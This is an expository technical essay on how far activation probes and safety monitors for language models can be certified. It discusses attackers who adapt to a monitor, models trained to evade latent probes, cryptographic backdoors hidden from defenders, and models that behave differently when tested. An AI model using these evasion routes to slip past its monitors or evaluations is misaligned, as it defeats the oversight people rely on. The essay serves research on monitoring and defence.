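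The failures are less informative than they sound, because most of a high-dimensional box lies in corners far from any data. Suppose that 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates contribute equally to the variation in the score. Over 10,000 samples, each coordinate ranges about 3.85 standard deviations either side of its mean. The worst corner combines all the extremes, which puts its score 3.85 × √4,096, or about 250, standard deviations below average, so no realistic classifier would pass. Some boxes also contained many harmless activations. GPT-2's single box had a precision of only 56%, so a classifier could pass the test there only by flagging a lot of harmless text.

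Kezins and colleagues answer the first objection by pointing to real misses. Some of the harmful statements that define the regions received scores between 0.002 and 0.070, below every threshold in use. These scores are good evidence that the classifiers miss some harmful statements, though in some cases the labels may be wrong instead. But the evidence came from an ordinary test, running the statements through the classifiers. A single such statement also makes any box that contains it fail.

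#### The probabilistic version

The other kind of region is a mixture of normal distributions fitted to the harmful activations. If an activation is normally distributed, its linear score is also normal, with mean w·μ + b and a variance that depends on w and the fitted covariances. The share of the fitted distribution above the threshold therefore has a simple formula. Kezins and colleagues call this share the certified coverage.

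| Classifier | Coverage, usual threshold | Coverage, cautious threshold | Test prompts caught, usual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90% | 98% | 85 of 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 80% | 100 of 100 |
| BERT | 55% | 100% | 86 of 100 |

The last column shows that these percentages are far from being guarantees about prompts. Llama caught all 100 harmful test prompts, so its miss rate on such prompts is at most 3% at 95% confidence, but the fitted distribution implies 20%. BERT caught 86 out of 100, which likewise rules out a detection rate as low as 55%. The coverage is a property of the fitted distribution, and there is no bound on how badly that distribution fits. Because Llama has thousands of dimensions, the researchers had to ignore all correlations between coordinates within each component.

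An ordinary held-out test would not require the fit. Kezins and colleagues had 10,000 harmful prompts that they had not used to train the classifiers. If the prompts are independent, that is enough to estimate the detection rate with a margin of error of 1.2 points.

#### What the regions leave out

Llama's single box contained only 23% of the harmful activations held out from its construction. Kezins and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models spread harmful content over a wide region, but the number of dimensions may explain much of the low figure. On any given coordinate, a new activation falls outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones with probability 2/9,901. With 4,096 independent coordinates, it would fall within the range on all of them only 44% of the time. With 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, the figure would be 86%, close to the 83% measured for GPT-2.

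Kezins and colleagues acknowledge the other gaps. The regions cover only the kind of harm in the data, here toxic statements, so a request for help with a weapon gets no certificate. The check covers only the final linear step, not how the rest of the model turns text into activations. No one can convert a failing corner back into a prompt, so a developer who finds one does not know what to add to the training data, or whether any text would produce it.

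## What if inputs are chosen in response to the monitor?

A certified miss rate is an average over some distribution of harmful prompts. If a probe's true miss rate is 1%, an attacker who draws 100 independent prompts from that distribution gets at least one past the probe with probability

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

If a monitor misses 1% of harmful prompts, an attacker who sends 299 independently drawn harmful prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one past it. A team needs 299 such prompts without a miss to certify a miss rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, and one persistent attacker can easily make that many attempts.

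If users can see which prompts the system blocks, an attacker facing a probe with a 1% miss rate needs 100 independent attempts on average to find a prompt the probe misses, and can then keep sending variations of that prompt. If all of this traffic comes from the region the probe misses, its miss rate is 100%, although the certificate still holds for the original distribution. Reducing the original miss rate to 0.1% would make the search ten times as long but would give no protection once the attacker had found a miss.

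Limiting the number of attempts can help more. If the operator closes an account at its first alarm, the attacker needs about 100 accounts to find one miss. But with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and independent false alarms, a harmless user who sends 1,000 prompts has a 63% chance of losing their account.

### Users, models and training

Users of a hosted model choose text, so they can reach only the activations that some prompt produces. They may see refusals but not scores or activations. They can also share prompts that work, so thousands of people who each make a few attempts can search as thoroughly as one person who makes thousands.

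The monitored model chooses the text it writes, and that text affects its later activations. The model can respond to a monitor only if it has information about the monitor, from its training or from the conversation. *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports that researchers have already trained models to evade probes on their activations.

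Training can favour behaviour that evades the monitor even if nobody intends it. If a developer penalises high probe scores, or keeps whichever version of a model sets off the fewest alarms, the process favours anything that lowers the score, which may be less harmful behaviour or equally harmful behaviour that the probe misses. A fresh labelled test of the final model would still give a valid certificate, but fewer alarms would not show that the model had become safer.

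### When the cost of changing an input is known

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, allow people to change their inputs after seeing the classifier. They model this as a game:

1. The designer publishes a classifier that outputs +1 (accept) or −1 (reject).
2. Each person starts with a true input x from a fixed distribution and can replace it with y at a cost c(x, y).
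3. A rejected person makes the cheapest change that leads to acceptance, provided it costs less than 2, the gain from moving from −1 to +1.
4. The designer's score is the share of people whose verdict, after any change, matches the true class of their original input.

For a monitor, acceptance means no alarm. The probe from the earlier example, with normally distributed scores whose means are two standard deviations apart, detects 37% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. If every attacker can lower a score by one standard deviation, detection falls to 9%. A designer who anticipates this can lower the threshold by the same amount, which restores detection to 37%. If harmless users don't change their prompts, the false-positive rate rises to 9%. If they can also lower their scores by one standard deviation, and do so whenever it avoids an alarm, the rate stays at 1%, but they have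 to reword about 8% of harmless prompts.

The designer must know the cost function to make this adjustment. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)).

Its accuracy can get arbitrarily close to the best possible in the game, however complicated the true classes are. For general costs, closely approximating the best accuracy is NP-hard. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) criticises separable costs as unrealistic because they assign zero cost to moving between any two inputs in at least one direction.

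Hardt and colleagues also tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard linear classifier even when spammers changed their messages only a little and the cost model was inaccurate. Spam is a favourable case, because a spammer who removes a malicious link defeats the purpose of the message. Similarly, a user who has to leave details out of a harmful request gets a less useful answer. But translating or encoding the request may preserve all of it with almost no effort, and a designer who overlooked this would have optimized the monitor against the wrong set of changes.

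Later work relaxes some of these assumptions. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the designer doesn't know the costs or the original inputs, but still learns each person's true label after classifying them. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies a secret classifier that people must estimate from examples. Hardt and colleagues advise against relying on secrecy, because information can leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions.

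### Retraining as the traffic responds

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, do not model what anyone wants. They assume only that deploying a classifier with parameters θ produces some distribution D(θ). Its performative risk is its expected loss on the distribution it causes:

PR(θ) = average under D(θ) of the loss of θ.

A classifier is performatively stable if no other classifier would do better on the distribution that the first one causes, so retraining it on its own traffic leaves it unchanged. Performative optimality is a different condition. A performatively optimal classifier has the lowest performative risk, which is a classifier's expected loss on the distribution that it causes itself.

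They illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature X is −1 or +1, the predicted probability of heads is ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. With μ = ε = 0.2, the best θ is 0.2 if feedback is ignored. Deploying that prediction changes the coin's bias, so retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually the stable value, 0.25. Retraining alone never reaches the optimal value, 0.33, which is higher because more extreme predictions make the coin easier to predict.

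Retraining converges when the traffic responds weakly enough. The condition has three parts:

- Changing the parameters by a distance Δ moves the distribution by at most LΔ.
- Moving the distribution by that much changes the slope of the average loss by at most βLΔ.
- If the loss has a curvature of at least α, its minimum then moves by at most βLΔ/α.

Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most ρ = Lβ/α. If ρ is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold, but if ρ is 0.99, the same reduction can take almost 700 rounds.

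Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that when ρ is only slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. A developer could increase α by penalising large weights more heavily, but they warn that this may eliminate the useful stable points.

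Attackers can easily violate the condition. Suppose a probe can detect either enciphered requests or requests disguised as stories, but not both at an acceptable false-positive rate. Attackers use whichever method it misses. If the team retrains the probe each month on the previous month's attacks, the attackers switch methods each time and the probe misses every current attack. A tiny change in the weights can make all the attackers switch, so no finite L describes their response. Perdomo and colleagues also require the same classifier to cause the same distribution whenever it is deployed. This is unrealistic if attackers learn, because the same probe may face crude attacks in January and better ones in June.

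Even when retraining converges, stability does not limit the miss rate. A stable probe is the best available for the traffic that results from deploying it, but it may still miss most attacks.

### Counting mistakes on any sequence

The perceptron algorithm trains a linear classifier one example at a time, and its guarantee assumes nothing about how the examples are distributed. It starts with w = 0 and classifies each activation h by the sign of w·h. It updates w only after a mistake, by adding yh, where y is the example's correct label (+1 or −1).

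Suppose every activation has length at most R, and some vector u of length 1 classifies the whole sequence correctly with a margin of at least γ, so that y(u·h) ≥ γ for every example. The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, however long the sequence is. To see why, let M be the number of mistakes so far:

1. Each mistake adds y(u·h), which is at least γ, to u·w. So u·w is at least Mγ.
2. Each mistake changes the squared length of w by 2y(w·h) + ‖h‖². The first term is at most zero because w was wrong, and the second is at most R². So ‖w‖² is at most MR².
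3. Since u has length 1, u·w is at most ‖w‖. Therefore Mγ ≤ R√M, which gives M ≤ (R/γ)².

With a relative margin γ/R of 0.1, the perceptron makes at most 100 mistakes. With a relative margin of 1/64, it makes at most 4,096. These bounds hold even if an adversary inspects w before choosing each example.

No deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than 100 mistakes when R/γ = 10 and there are at least 100 dimensions. An adversary can present 100 activations of length R at right angles to one another and give each the label the algorithm did not predict. A vector u that combines the 100 directions equally, with signs matching the labels, classifies them all correctly with a margin of R/10.

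The bound applies to false alarms and misses combined and does not limit when they occur. If a long stream contains only 100 harmful prompts, the monitor could miss all of them without violating the bound.

#### Labels after each mistake

The perceptron can correct a mistake only if someone supplies the true label, and reviewers who see only alarms never label a miss. The attacker can then keep sending a prompt that the monitor missed, so the number of misses has no limit.

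Reviewing a random sample of the silent prompts restores a bound on misses. If reviewers check each silent prompt with probability q, independently of everything the attacker knows, the expected number of misses is at most (R/γ)²/q. For R/γ = 10 and q = 1%, the bound is 10,000 misses instead of 100. At a million prompts a day, reviewers would have to read about 10,000 silent prompts daily.

Delayed labels have a similar effect. If each label arrives 1,000 prompts late, an attacker can repeat a successful prompt 1,000 times before the first correction. If the team ignores labels for predictions made with outdated weights, the monitor makes at most about 100,000 mistakes in total.

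#### A margin that survives the attack

The vector u must separate the activations that the probe receives. If an attacker can give a harmful prompt the same activation as a harmless one, no linear classifier can classify both correctly, and an attacker who alternates between them can cause mistakes without limit. If the probe averages over all tokens, a short attack inside a very long prompt produces nearly the same activation as the prompt would without the attack.

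*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three points. In terms of a monitor, B = (0, −1) is harmless, A = (−1, 0) and C = (−0.5, −1) are harmful, and a score of zero or more means no alarm. Anyone can move a point by up to 0.5, and will do so if it avoids an alarm.

After a first mistake on A, the perceptron has w = (1, 0). C then moves to (0, −1), where B is, and avoids an alarm. The correction gives w = (1, 1), which raises a false alarm on B, because B is 0.71 from the boundary, too far to cross it. Correcting that error restores w = (1, 0), and the cycle repeats. Yet w = (1, 0.5) would classify all three correctly, because B could move far enough to avoid an alarm and the other two could not.

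Ahmadi and colleagues repair the algorithm by estimating where each point might have been before it moved and requiring a score above a positive threshold. This bounds the number of mistakes, even when the distance people can move is unknown in advance. The bound still requires a true label after each mistake, original points that are separable with a margin, and people who can all move about the same distance.

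*The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) presents a method that needs labels only for some of the rejected examples. For a monitor, those would be prompts that raised an alarm, which reviewers see anyway. The method assumes that people change their inputs only when the change will succeed, so any rejected input must be unaltered. Attackers who experiment and sometimes fail would break this assumption.

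#### Without a margin

If points can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary, an adversary can force a mistake every time, even in one dimension. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label is positive above some unknown cutoff. The adversary presents 0.5 and declares the label to be the opposite of the algorithm's prediction. If that label is positive, the cutoff is below 0.5, and the adversary presents 0.25 next. Otherwise it presents 0.75. Each label halves the interval that can contain the cutoff, but some cutoff always fits all the labels, so the adversary can keep forcing mistakes forever.

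On the same problem with independent examples, an algorithm that uses the smallest positive example as its cutoff needs only 299 examples to have an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The adversary succeeds by choosing points ever closer to the boundary, a sequence that independent sampling rarely produces.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) finds a similar obstacle when an algorithm learns from counterexamples near its training points. For linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, there is no bound on the number of counterexamples the algorithm may need unless the adversary's precision is limited.

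Computers store activations with finite precision, so the number of forced mistakes for a real probe is finite. In the one-dimensional example with 16-bit numbers, it is about 16. For 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, an algorithm could always predict by majority vote among the linear classifiers that still fit the data, so each mistake would rule out at least half of them. Counting the possible classifiers gives a bound of about 270 million mistakes, which is too large to be useful.

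### Can cryptography hide a trigger from a probe?

The attacks so far exploit a particular probe's errors. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) makes the broader claim that no efficient probe can detect certain kinds of misbehaviour. The argument uses a pseudorandom function, which turns an input x and a secret key k into an output Fₖ(x). Without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function from a truly random one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions exist, as cryptographers generally assume.

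In Haralambiev's construction, a model misbehaves on trigger inputs, for example every x for which the first bit of Fₖ(x) is 1. The main theorem is that someone who can only query the model has at most a negligible advantage over guessing when predicting whether a new input is a trigger. If an efficient predictor could do better, one could run it on an unknown function and check its predictions on new inputs. Predictions that beat guessing would show that the function was pseudorandom, because the bits of a truly random function are unpredictable.

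Corollary A.11 extends this result to linear probes, assuming that the activation z(x) can be computed efficiently from the input x and that the probe is trained on a reasonable number of samples. Haralambiev treats the two steps together as an efficient predictor and applies the theorem.

This proof fails once the key k is in the model's weights. The model needs k to recognise triggers, so its activation depends on k as well as x. The proof requires computing predictions for new inputs without k, but these activations can't be computed without it. If the unknown function is truly random, no model of manageable size can even contain it.

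A counterexample shows that the corollary is false as stated. Suppose the model computes the first bit of Fₖ(x) and stores it in one coordinate of its activation. Both assumptions hold, but a probe that reads this coordinate detects every trigger without error. If each of the other 4,095 coordinates, thresholded at a fixed value, matches the labels only by chance, 18 labelled prompts are enough to identify the right coordinate with more than 95% probability.

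A real model's earlier layers might represent the bit in a form that no linear probe can read, but the model's behaviour eventually has to depend on it. In most language models, the score for each possible next token is a linear function of the final activation. If harmful replies always begin with one token and harmless replies with another, the difference between the two tokens' scores is a linear probe that detects the triggers.

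Haralambiev acknowledges that the theorem treats the model's internal computation as a black box, and leaves the case where an observer can see inside as a conjecture. The theorem therefore applies to a filter that reads only the prompt, but not to a probe. The paper's experiments don't show that the result extends to probes. Their triggers were questions about weight loss, which are easy to recognise from the text, and the probes were trained on general questions about honesty and danger instead of labelled triggers. The experiments can show that such a probe fails to transfer, but not that detection is computationally hard.

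#### A defender who can see everything

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove a hardness result that does allow the defender to inspect the whole model. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f with outputs 0 and 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* that differs from f on x* but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
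4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, along with a full description of the function, and must say which case it is.

With unlimited computing time, the defender almost always wins if ε is much smaller than 1/D, where D is the VC dimension of the class of functions. The defender trains new functions on small samples of the suspect function's outputs and takes their majority vote on the given input. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the defender rejects the input. Because f and f* rarely differ, most of the small samples contain no inputs where they differ, so the new functions resemble the original.

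Rarer backdoors are therefore easier to detect. For linear classifiers with D = 4,097, the proof gives the defender about a 94% chance of winning if f and f* differ on one input in a million. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a VC dimension of about 8 billion, the proof gives the same chance only if f and f* differ on at most one input in two trillion.

But the strategy takes exponential time, and for some functions no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof combines a pseudorandom function with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that an efficient observer cannot tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. The attacker's original function is an obfuscated program that computes a pseudorandom bit for each input. The backdoored version uses an altered key that works on every input except x*, where the program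 returns the opposite of the original bit.

This defeats efficient probes as well, since a probe computes its score from the program and the input, both of which the defender already has. In Haralambiev's construction, the model computes whether an input is a trigger, so its activations can reveal the answer. In the construction of Christiano and colleagues, the altered key lacks the information needed to compute the original bit at x*, so no calculation inside the program can reveal that the output is wrong. A defender with the original key could detect the error by computing the correct bit.

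This is a worst-case result, and the changed bit is not harmful in itself. A monitor that can recognise a harmful reply does not need to know what the original model would have written. According to the Alignment Research Center's companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything as precise as this construction. But the post also notes that most trained networks are hard to understand in practice, and suggests that observing the training process might give a defender the missing information, much as the original key would.

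Some structures, such as decision trees, are easy to defend. A decision tree takes an input through a series of yes-or-no questions to a leaf that gives the answer. Christiano and colleagues show that, for uniformly random inputs, the defender can reject inputs that reach an unusually deep leaf. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the original and backdoored trees can disagree on at most a fraction ε of inputs, here one in a trillion. The trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's paths through both of them, so the depths of the trigger's two leaves must add up to at least 40 to keep this group small enough. A random trigger has less than a 0.05% chance of reaching a leaf deeper than 20 in the original tree. Otherwise, its leaf in the backdoored tree is at least 20 deep, while a random input reaches a leaf that deep in the original tree less than 0.1% of the time.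 This defence uses information about how the function reaches its answer, as activation probes are meant to do, but nobody has proved a comparable result for language models.

### Models that behave differently under test

A model might also treat any sign that it is in deployment as a trigger. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies what tests can reveal about a model whose unsafe behaviour is rare under evaluation and common in deployment. The paper cites earlier work for the claim that models can recognise tests, but does not measure this itself.

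Let the trigger occur in a share ε of test prompts and a share δ of deployment prompts, and let L be the additional loss when it occurs. If an evaluator sees only the model's outputs on m independent test prompts, any estimate of the deployment risk has a worst-case expected error of at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With ε = 0.1%, δ = 50% and L = 1, the minimum error is 11 percentage points after 100 prompts. The evaluator needs about 3,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger. If the model detects every test, ε is zero and the minimum error stays at 12.5 percentage points however many prompts the evaluator tries.

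Srivastava also proves a cryptographic version in which every deployment prompt is a trigger but no efficient evaluator can find one. This result holds only if the evaluator cannot run the function the model uses to check for triggers. Anyone who could run it could construct a trigger directly, so the result doesn't cover a developer who can extract that function from the weights.

Probes avoid the limit on black-box testing because they can read the model's internal state in deployment. To estimate how often triggers occur there, Srivastava corrects the observed alarm rate for the probe's errors:

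estimated share of triggers = (alarm rate − false-positive rate)/(detection rate − false-positive rate).

For a monitor with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate, the theorem requires about 63,000 samples each from deployment and evaluation to estimate the overall risk to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

This guarantee assumes that deployment samples are independent and that the team knows the probe's error rates in deployment. The detection rate may change if the model's internal state differs between testing and deployment. Suppose 10% of deployment prompts are triggers, but the probe detects only 40% of them instead of the 80% measured in tests. The alarm rate is then 4.9%, and the formula gives an estimate that 4.9% of prompts are triggers. If the probe detects none of the triggers, the estimate is zero.

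Test prompts are also a poor way to measure the detection rate, because triggers are rare among them and may not resemble the ones in deployment. The team could instead sample completed conversations from deployment, which the model had no reason to treat as tests. Reviewers would again have to search the conversations that raised no alarm, and also recognise misbehaviour that may look harmless in the transcript.
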